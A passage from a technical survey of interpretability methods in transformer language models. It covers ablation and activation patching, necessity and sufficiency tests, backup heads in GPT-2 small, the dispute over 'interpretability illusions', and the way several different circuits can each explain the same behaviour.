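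At training step 2,000, disabling both heads, 3.1 and 3.2, did much more damage to the representations in that layer than disabling either one alone. By the last checkpoints, disabling 3.2 alone did almost as much damage as disabling both, so the conditional importance of 3.1 given 3.2 had fallen from substantial to nearly zero. Rivière and Trott call this kind of shift "passing the baton". They also found that, in general, losing 3.1 hurt earlier in training and losing 3.2 hurt later. Researchers who studied this pair at different checkpoints could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the heads cover for each other.

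The result comes from a tiny model, whose representations at the end of training explained only about 15% of the variation in the human judgments, compared with 64% for agreement between people. Rivière and Trott disabled the heads by zeroing the weights that set where each head attends, so each head still wrote something to the residual stream. They ablated heads only in the main training run. The nine other runs of the same model that they examined developed such heads at similar times, but the most attentive head was in the third layer in roughly half of those runs and in the fourth layer in the rest.

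### The cost of searching combinations

Conditional co-ablation needs relatively few runs because it tests one candidate at a time. For 141 candidates it takes 284 runs over the test prompts, two for each candidate and two shared by all of them. Each score includes every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, but only as a sum. With three name movers, the sum covers three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a score of zero does not show that there are no interactions.

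A search without a starting set takes far more computation. Gong and colleagues report that a single pass over the candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, takes about 180 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair of heads would take about a day, every triple about a year, and every group of four about 250 years. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues accept that only a full combinatorial search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and suggest using automated methods to group components by function to reduce the number of combinations to try. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in a similar way, by removing a group of heads they already knew did the same job.

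Computing Shapley values exactly runs into the same problem, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Sampling random removal orders is feasible, and it can reveal equal copies without anyone having to guess the pair, because each copy is removed after the other in half of all orders and then shows an effect. In a real network, though, half of the other heads are already gone on average when a given head is removed, so the behaviour may have failed before either copy is removed.

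Greedy searches are a compromise that takes less computation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that looks for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's storytelling resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The procedure scores each head by removing it alone. It then removes heads in order of score, adding one head at a time to the removed set, until a classifier gives the target type of speech a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restores heads one by one as long as the probability stays above 0.5. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, compared with 23 for a method that repeatedly sampled whole sets of heads.

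The restoring step ensures that every head left in the set is needed there, so a pair of live copies can stay in the set even though neither has any effect alone. But single-head scores determine the order in which heads enter, so copies with no effect alone enter late. The search also stops at the first set that works, and another set may work equally well.

Testing only a sample of combinations can miss the ones that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues could not test every set that contained the marked pieces, so they drew some at random and used an optimizer to look for the most damaging ones. The worst partial removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that it found shifted the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the increase shows that a short search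 can miss far more damaging removals.

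## Tests of sufficiency

Joint ablation reveals a copy only when the experimenter removes every other copy in the same run, which means guessing where the others are. A test of sufficiency avoids this guess by supplying or keeping one part while the rest of the network lacks the information, and checking whether the behaviour appears. A part that can produce the behaviour by itself should pass, however many copies it has.

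### Keeping, restoring and injecting

The most direct test of sufficiency is to keep a chosen set of parts and ablate everything else. If the network still performs the task, the set is sufficient for it when combined with whatever average values the ablated parts still supply. Wang and colleagues tested the 26 attention heads of the Mary and John circuit this way.

A restoration test needs two prompts. An example in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, uses "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. The experimenter saves the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation with its clean value. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that value was enough to bring back the clean behaviour. With $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one,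 the effect of restoring a variable $V$ is

$$Y(x'\mid \text{do}(V=V(x))) - Y(x').$$

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the rest of the network has that information in either run. The test can identify parts that distinguish the two landmarks, but not parts that do the same thing for both, such as whatever makes the model answer with a place.

In an injection test, the experimenter takes an ordinary input that lacks some property and sets a variable to the value it would have if the property were present. The value may come from a matched prompt, which makes the test a restoration, or it may be an average or a learned direction. Success on many different inputs supports the broader claim that the variable controls the behaviour across inputs, although an injected value can act through a route the network does not normally use.

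A variable can pass these tests because it carries the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Replacing the neuron's output, the head's output or either word's embedding with its value from a prompt of random words breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. Restoring only the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run brings the completion back, because that value already depends on both words. Restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The neuron is therefore sufficient even though the circuit also needs the head. Similarly, restoring the entire final vector at the last position would bring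 back any prediction without showing how the network made it.

Restoring one variable $V$ in a corrupted run amounts to starting from the clean run and ablating every other part that $V$ does not influence, because those parts keep their corrupted values. This removes the parallel copies even if the experimenter does not know where they are, and it takes one run per part instead of one per combination of parts. If ten copies are active, restoring any one of them brings back the whole output.

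### AND and OR

The same large removal makes restoration miss parts that only work together. The table compares restoration with corruption, which replaces a part's value in the clean run with its value on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoration denoising and corruption noising. Each entry is the change in the output. A, B and C equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, except the dormant backup, which is 0 on both.

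| Arrangement | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A + B | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A, with B as a dormant backup | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| (A AND B) OR C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the output needs both parts (an AND), corrupting either one destroys it. If both are corrupted, restoring only one does nothing because the other is still missing. When either part is enough (an OR), corrupting one leaves the output intact because the other still produces it, but if both are corrupted, restoring one recovers the output. The test for necessity therefore finds the parts of an AND and misses those of an OR, and the test for sufficiency does the reverse. Both tests find parts whose contributions add.

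The drop from corrupting A minus the rise from restoring it is the interaction, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call INT. It is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the sum. They call the effect measured by restoration the pure effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, since either the original head or its backup is enough for the model to work. The comparison holds for removal, but not for restoring a dormant backup, because restoration copies the value the head had in the clean run, where it did almost nothing. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small fits this pattern. It matters much more once the name movers are removed, but its pure effect is only about 0.12 in the figures from Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues. The four backups that already copy "Mary" in the intact model are much easier to find by restoration.

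Neither test detects A in the last row of the table. Corrupting A doesn't change the output because C still supplies it, and restoring A doesn't recover the output because B is still missing. Failing both tests is better evidence that a variable is idle than failing one, but not proof.

### Faithful circuits that omit the backups

Keep-only tests miss redundant parts for a different reason. A set with one copy performs as well as a set with both. Wang and colleagues describe a network with two identical, separate circuits joined by an OR. Keeping either circuit is enough for the task, but a full explanation should include both because the network uses both. Their paper proposes three criteria for judging a circuit, and only the first is a plain keep-only test.

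Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For a given set of heads, $F$ is the average logit difference between the two names when the experimenter mean-ablates every head outside that set. The experimenter never ablates the MLP layers, so the results apply to the chosen heads together with the MLPs.

The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56. The second is completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

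$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. The circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the whole model. If $K$ is empty, this is the test of faithfulness. In the OR example, let $C$ be only the first of the two circuits, and let $K$ be all of it. Nothing remains of $C$, so it fails the task, but the model still has the second circuit and succeeds. The difference is large, and the first circuit is incomplete.

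Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to GPT-2 small by testing a naive circuit with the name movers and the heads that feed them, but no backups or negative name movers. With a faithfulness score of 0.1, it matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did. A keep-only test would therefore favour the circuit that omits the backups, which contribute little while the name movers are present. The omission shows up when $K$ is the name movers, because the full model keeps most of its preference for "Mary" without them, but the naive circuit has no heads left that write the answer.

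A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Ablating random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small differences for their full circuit. A greedy search, which built up $K$ to make the difference as large as possible, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The full circuit did about as badly as the naive one on this harder test. The full circuit therefore behaves like the model under some ablations but not others.

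The third criterion, minimality, guards against adding parts that do nothing. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. This is the conditional importance of $v$ given $K$, measured inside the circuit. In the OR example, a part of the first circuit matters once the second is gone, so both circuits pass. Every one of the 26 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some $K$. That is a low bar, especially as the experimenters could choose a different $K$ for each head.

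### Searching in both directions

A completeness test can show that a circuit is missing a backup, but it gives no efficient way to find the backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for circuits by corrupting and restoring at the same time. The method works with edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. It classifies the edges entering a component as forming an AND gate, an OR gate or an "ADDER" gate, in which the inputs add up.

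They use a simpler definition of completeness than Wang and colleagues do, because sampling subsets can be unreliable. They call a circuit complete if removing all of it badly damages performance on the task. Under this definition, the smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit has every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate, since breaking one required input is enough to stop the gate. Each criterion therefore allows a circuit to omit edges that the network uses. Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness is stricter because it includes faithfulness.

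Most existing searches only corrupt, and Chen and colleagues explain what three common kinds do with an OR gate:

- A greedy search corrupts one edge, sees no change and removes that edge for good. When it reaches the second edge, the output depends on it, so the search keeps it. The order of the search decides which copy survives.
- A search that estimates effects from gradients leaves all the other edges intact while it scores each one, so it finds neither.
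- A search that learns which edges to keep is penalized for size. It keeps one copy, and the random starting values decide which.

Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. An activation of $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, where $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, makes an AND gate, and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ makes an OR gate. The same searches, run in the restoring direction, found both OR edges but had the corresponding difficulty with the AND gate.

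Chen and colleagues' combined method runs each search in both directions on GPT-2 small. They tested it on the Mary and John task, on predicting a later year after "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and on choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They label an edge AND if it appears only in the corrupting search, OR if it appears only in the restoring search, and ADDER if it appears in both. If the corrupting search kept many more edges than the restoring search, the extra ADDER edges would be mislabeled AND, so they compared circuits with equal numbers of edges.

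They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component, on the Mary and John task. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, and removing a second ADDER edge added substantially to the damage. These results support the labels, although the single removals partly repeat the test that assigned them.

At matched sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found in both directions did more damage than removing one found by corrupting alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method, which misses OR edges completely. Circuits found in both directions also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. On the Mary and John task, using the method that learns which edges to keep, pairs found by corrupting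 alone differed on 8.4 more edges than pairs found in both directions when circuits had 100 edges, and on 509.5 more when they had 5,000.

Chen and colleagues attribute this growth to larger circuits containing more OR gates. But most of the growth comes from circuit size, since the excess is about 8% of the edges in the smaller circuit and 10% in the larger one. For the greedy search, the excess falls from 3.4% to 2.5% of the edges. The combined search seems to remove some arbitrary choices, but these figures are weak evidence that OR gates become more common in larger circuits.

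Keep-only performance improved much less. Except with the gradient method, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by corrupting alone, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. This would be expected if the added edges are redundant, since adding a second copy does not raise the score on a keep-only test.

The labels also matched the known roles of the heads. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates combined edges from heads with different roles. However, the three name movers appeared as an ADDER gate at the output, although the model does almost as well without them. This is probably because corrupting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves its edges to later heads intact, so the backup heads that would compensate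 for removing the whole name mover do not respond.

### Keeping a circuit and then deleting it

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied both a keep-only test and a removal test to the same circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many parts.

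Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, for example closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at or below 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, when every other node was frozen at its average over the training data. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections.

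They also ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, and performance dropped severely. This test is more informative than the keep-only test, because the search had already selected the circuits for passing it. The search also penalized size, so it would have left a redundant second path out of the circuit, and that path could have sustained the task after the circuit was ablated. The severe drop is evidence against a complete second path, but not against partial backups.

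These networks contained some redundancy. When Gao and colleagues simplified by hand a circuit that counts nested brackets, they removed some apparently redundant nodes and scaled up others to compensate. They describe the redundancy as probably harmless, but warn that merging nodes can hide cases where a group of nodes carries several concepts at once. They also regard mean ablation as an imperfect test of faithfulness. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to large models.

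Gao and colleagues combined removal and injection on something closer to a feature. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model's circuit for closing strings, they chose a channel that ablation had shown to be important and that was positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. They took the difference between the channel's values on single-quoted and double-quoted strings, translated it through the bridge, and added it to the ordinary model's activations on a double-quoted string. The probability of a single quote rose steeply as they scaled up this addition. The same test on a second channel, which marks lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

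This is only a partial two-way test, because the removal took place in the sparse model and the injection in the ordinary one. The injection shows that the translated direction can change the ordinary model's answer, but not whether that model needs the direction. The ordinary model may have other copies of the quote type that would preserve the answer if the direction were removed.

### Disagreement without redundancy

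When restoring a part has a large effect and removing it has a small one, redundancy or repair is the natural explanation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise without any repair. In its model, several parts contribute to a score whose sign decides which of two rules the network applies. Suppose there are two parts, and each contributes −0.5 on one input, for a total of −1, and 1 on a matched input.

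Copying one part's value from the matched input to the first input changes the score to $1-0.5=0.5$. This flips the sign, so the part seems sufficient to change the decision. Setting the same part to zero leaves a score of −0.5, which doesn't change the decision, so the part seems unnecessary. Both tests give the same results for the other part. In general, copying moves the score by the difference between the part's contributions on the two inputs, here 1.5, while zero ablation moves it by the size of the contribution on the first input, here 0.5, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

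Khemais describes this as redundancy, but the parts are not redundant in the sense of two live copies, because removing one halves the score. The yes-or-no decision hides this loss. The replacement value is the other reason for the disagreement. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, copying the matched value takes the part from +1 to −1, while zero takes it only to +⅓. Corrupting and restoring with the same two inputs would agree here, since each would change the score by 1.5. It therefore makes sense that *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists zero ablation separately from corrupting. It labels corrupting a test of necessity and zeroing only a measure of the effect of removal.

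Khemais's ablations change the network's weights instead of its activations. For a single component, the two methods give identical values everywhere in the network as long as they remove the same direction, so editing weights does not itself cause the disagreement.

Khemais also tested the idea on small transformers trained to look up values in a list of pairs. A marker indicated whether the network should read the displayed key literally or first undo a fixed scrambling. In one network, copying the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats brought the score to a median of 104% of its target and changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed the same output still left 57% of answers correct in the format tested, though with so many wrong answers the component was hardly dispensable. Almost all of the errors came from reading the scrambled key literally, so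 the ablation had removed the unscrambling and left the lookup intact. The theory allows for this disagreement between copying and ablation, but repair by later layers could also have contributed to it.

The theory assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged, but this assumption fails when a network has backups. Khemais measured how far real ablations departed from it in 39 combinations of networks and removed parts. The theory predicted the damaged network's answer less often when the departure was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations suggested a cutoff between good and bad predictions, but it did not hold in the other 25. The theory therefore works well when parts simply add up, but not for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

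An experimenter can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by corrupting and restoring the same part with the same pair of prompts, and measuring logits instead of decisions. If the two changes in logits are equal in size, the part does not interact with the rest of the network on those prompts, and a smaller effect from zero ablation comes from the replacement value. If restoring has the larger effect, other parts are compensating for the loss.

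## What sufficiency tests wrongly count

Tests of sufficiency can count variables that a network does not use, because supplying a value may produce the right behaviour through a route that plays no part in ordinary runs. In a redundant network, several separate sets of parts may also each be sufficient, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

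Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an unused route can pass when an experimenter replaces the value along one direction instead of a whole component's output. Let $h$ be the activations in the run that the experimenter changes, $h'$ the activations on another input, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patch gives $h$ the same amount of $v$ that $h'$ has:

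$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$. The hidden units are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, which they call causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows a patch from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally.

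| | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ (output ignores it) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $h_2$ (dormant) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ (carries the input) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patched network outputs 5, as if its input had been 5, although $h_3$ is still 1. The amount of $v$ differs between the two runs only because $h_1$ differs. The patch spreads that difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ passes it to the output. Patching $h_1$ alone would do nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching $h_2$ alone would do nothing because it is zero in both runs.

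Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the order of the names, and the name movers, and it contributes little to the task. The researchers applied distributed alignment search to its 3,072 neurons. This method uses gradient descent to learn a direction whose value controls the model's answer when swapped between inputs. Swapping that value between sentences with the names in opposite orders removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching all the neurons together increased the preference by 8%.

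The layer's output has only 768 entries, so the output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. When the researchers dropped the part of the learned direction that the matrix maps to zero, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction learned in the residual stream after layer 8 removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model then favoured the wrong name. It still removed 127.5% without the part that the name movers cannot read.

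Makelov and colleagues expect directions that sufficiency tests wrongly count as features in most MLP layers that lie between two parts communicating through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal between them, so some direction among its neurons will vary with it, and the layer's output matrix can write to almost any direction in the stream. The learned weights hardly matter, since the search found a direction with an even stronger effect when random weights replaced them. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream. Everything written at a position passes through it, so an earlier part cannot send the signal around the patch.

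The effect also matters for experiments that change the facts a model recalls. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that patching along certain directions in MLP layers changed a recalled fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. The patch stopped working when they removed the ignored part of each direction. They also showed that a common method of editing facts in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to this kind of patch. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

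### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the Stanford group that developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these results reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. Their main objection is that the test, which drops the part of a direction that the network ignores, also rejects directions widely considered genuine.

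Their example is $h_3$ in the copying network. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which does not affect the output, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the effect of patching along the full direction. By this test, $h_3$ looks like an illusion, even though it is the only unit that carries the input.

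The output is 1.8 only if the remainder keeps its own length of about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the disputed direction, so it and $h_3$ both pass the test. Without rescaling, the disputed direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ only 20%. With rescaling, the test cannot distinguish them in this network because the output is a single number and every remainder therefore points the same way. The test is more informative for an MLP layer whose output has 768 entries.

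The copying network also has a second description, which both groups recognize. Instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$, take the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. Along with $h_3$, they contribute

$$y = x - x + x.$$

In this description, the network holds two copies of the input and an eraser that cancels one of them. Patching along the disputed direction replaces the first $x$ with 5 and leaves $x$ at 1 in the other two terms, which gives 5. This is the complete erasure network with a second copy added, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. They argue that there are better grounds for choosing in real models, because heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work and a description that mixes them is less natural. They also think it unlikely that many strong features cancel almost exactly, and they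 admit that there is no settled definition of the true explanation.

Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The learned direction in the MLP layer changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's output barely changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the difference between the two names' logits halves. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one that reliably shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it seldom changes the top choice.

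Wu and colleagues objected that, in the experiments on facts, each learned direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on others. Such a direction may simply return the answer from the other prompt.

Both groups think that MLP layer 8 carries hardly any information about name order. Wu and colleagues concluded this after repeating the search, which succeeded in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups disagree about what a successful patch would have meant. Suppose a direction controls the answer when patched, but another direction cancels it in every ordinary run. Wu and colleagues would count it as part of the network's causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues would say it is probably an artefact.

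Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, consider the debate resolved once each side states its goals, because a direction that lets a researcher predict and control the model is useful whatever it represents. Prediction and control are enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but they don't show whether the intact network uses the variable, which a definition of a feature should establish.

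### Values that the network never produces

In the copying network, the experimenter took the patched value from a real run, so the patched activations contain the same amount of $v$ that the input 5 produces. But no input produces the combination $(3, 2, 1)$, because $h_2$ is zero on all of them. Wu and colleagues write that swapping values between inputs keeps the activations within the set that inputs can produce. This is true at the patched location when the experimenter replaces all of the activations there, which here gives $(5, 0, 5)$, but it can be false when the experimenter patches only one direction.

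An injected value can also be too large. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, natural values lie between +1 and −1. Researchers who steer a model often add a multiple of the difference between two cases. Adding four times the difference gives a dose of −7, the largest Ahmad and colleagues tested. At doses beyond −1, the layer 31 neuron in Mistral, a counterweight in ordinary runs, supported the right verdict by as much as 3.2 logits, summed over a true and a false statement. An experimenter who looked only at the strongest injection would wrongly conclude that the neuron supports the right verdict in ordinary runs.

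The simplest precaution is to record the variable on ordinary inputs and keep the injected value within its usual range and typical size. For a learned direction, the experimenter should check the part that affects later layers separately from the part that doesn't. In the layer 8 MLP, the part with no effect on the output distinguished the two name orders much more sharply than the part that affects it. A measurement along the whole direction would have looked normal, even though the patch pushed the part that affects the output well outside its usual range.

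A further check is to replace a neuron's value with its value on another real input, which can give a very different result from using an artificial value such as zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because they hardly varied from question to question. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, and zero was an abnormal value for it. These neurons would pass the ablation criterion without carrying any information about a particular city.

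Patching in real values can still give a misleading result, so the experimenter also needs to test real values with the wrong content. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the question about the country shifted the preference from "Paris" to "France". The patch caused this kind of shift in 10 of 11 question chains in two of the models and in 8 of 10 in the third, while patching random neurons never did. But values from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer, and the patch had not necessarily supplied "France".

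Another control is to run the whole search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends doing this routinely. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The layer 8 direction fails this test, because the search finds a direction at least as strong in a network with random weights.

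### Several sufficient sets

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. If a computation has two live copies, $a$ and $b$, each is a minimal sufficient set by itself, so there is no single smallest circuit. Preferring simpler explanations does not help, because the two are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when an output has the form "A or B", swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

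Méloux and colleagues counted the circuits that pass a sufficiency test in networks small enough to search completely. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether the rest still gave the right answers. Of these, 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

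They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if giving them their values from another input changed the output just as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

A larger experiment varied the hidden layers from two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. This suggests that spare capacity accounts for some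 of the ambiguity.

The counts include every circuit that makes no errors, so a circuit with unneeded neurons counts separately from the smaller circuit inside it. Many of the 85 may overlap heavily. The networks are tiny compared with language models, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They report that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

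Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different sets of connections that could do the Mary and John task with all other connections set to zero. They penalized each new set for overlapping with the earlier one. With either of two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, the model gave the right name every time. The two sets shared only 96 connections, about twice the 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share. As the search found more sets, up to 20, the number of connections common to all of them fell steadily.

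Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their result from backup heads because they take both sets to be working alternatives in normal operation. But in their own test, removing either set from the intact model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the smaller set leaves 1,193 of the other set's 1,289 connections in place, so if both sets were working copies, the remaining one should have been enough for the task. The few shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere once part of it is missing. The search also rewarded sets whose removal breaks the task.

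Each set may also work only because all the other connections are zeroed. Zeroing about 96% of the connections puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and choosing more than a thousand connections by optimization is itself a kind of training. The result shows that sufficiency does not identify a unique circuit, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model runs several circuits at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites more direct evidence from a larger model, a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B that found several pathways writing the answer at the same time.

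Yavuz's count is smaller but complete, because the experiment tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. The full group was seldom needed, and the smallest subset that shifted the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group shifted the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 chains where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and did not check the separate subsets by letting the model write out its answers.

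### Three ways to combine the tests

Three rules might work better than testing for necessity or sufficiency alone. The first counts a variable as a feature only if it is both necessary and sufficient, the second if it is either one, and the third if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The table applies these rules to the small networks. In the table, a part counts as sufficient if the output is at least as high as before when the experimenter removes every other part and lets this one respond.

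| Part | Necessary | Sufficient | Both | Either | In a minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two live copies | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Main part with a full backup | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The dormant backup | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One of two required steps | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| A in "(A and B) or C" | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Counterweight | no | no | no | no | no |
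| Disputed direction in the copying network | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring a feature to be both necessary and sufficient is the strictest rule, and it does worst. It rejects live copies and any part with a complete backup because they are not necessary, and each of two required steps because neither is sufficient alone. Adding a necessity test also does not guard against dormant pathways, since the combined rule still accepts the disputed direction. Removing that direction in the run on input 1 changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Keeping only that direction gives $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and an output of 1.

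Counting every part that passes either test recovers the copies, the main part and the required steps, but it also includes whatever either test wrongly counts. The dormant backup passes, although it contributed nothing in the intact run, and so do Yavuz's nearly constant neurons when the experimenter removes them by zeroing. This rule still misses A in "(A and B) or C", because A fails both tests.

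Counting every member of a minimal sufficient set includes A, because A and B together are enough and neither is enough alone. C alone is a smaller sufficient set, but A and B still qualify if "minimal" means that no member can be dropped. This rule is the best of the three at finding redundant parts, but it also counts the dormant backup. It could count far too much of a large model. If a search keeps finding new sufficient sets with little overlap, as it did in GPT-2, a growing share of the network belongs to at least one of them. The rule takes a lot of computation, because it requires a search over combinations.

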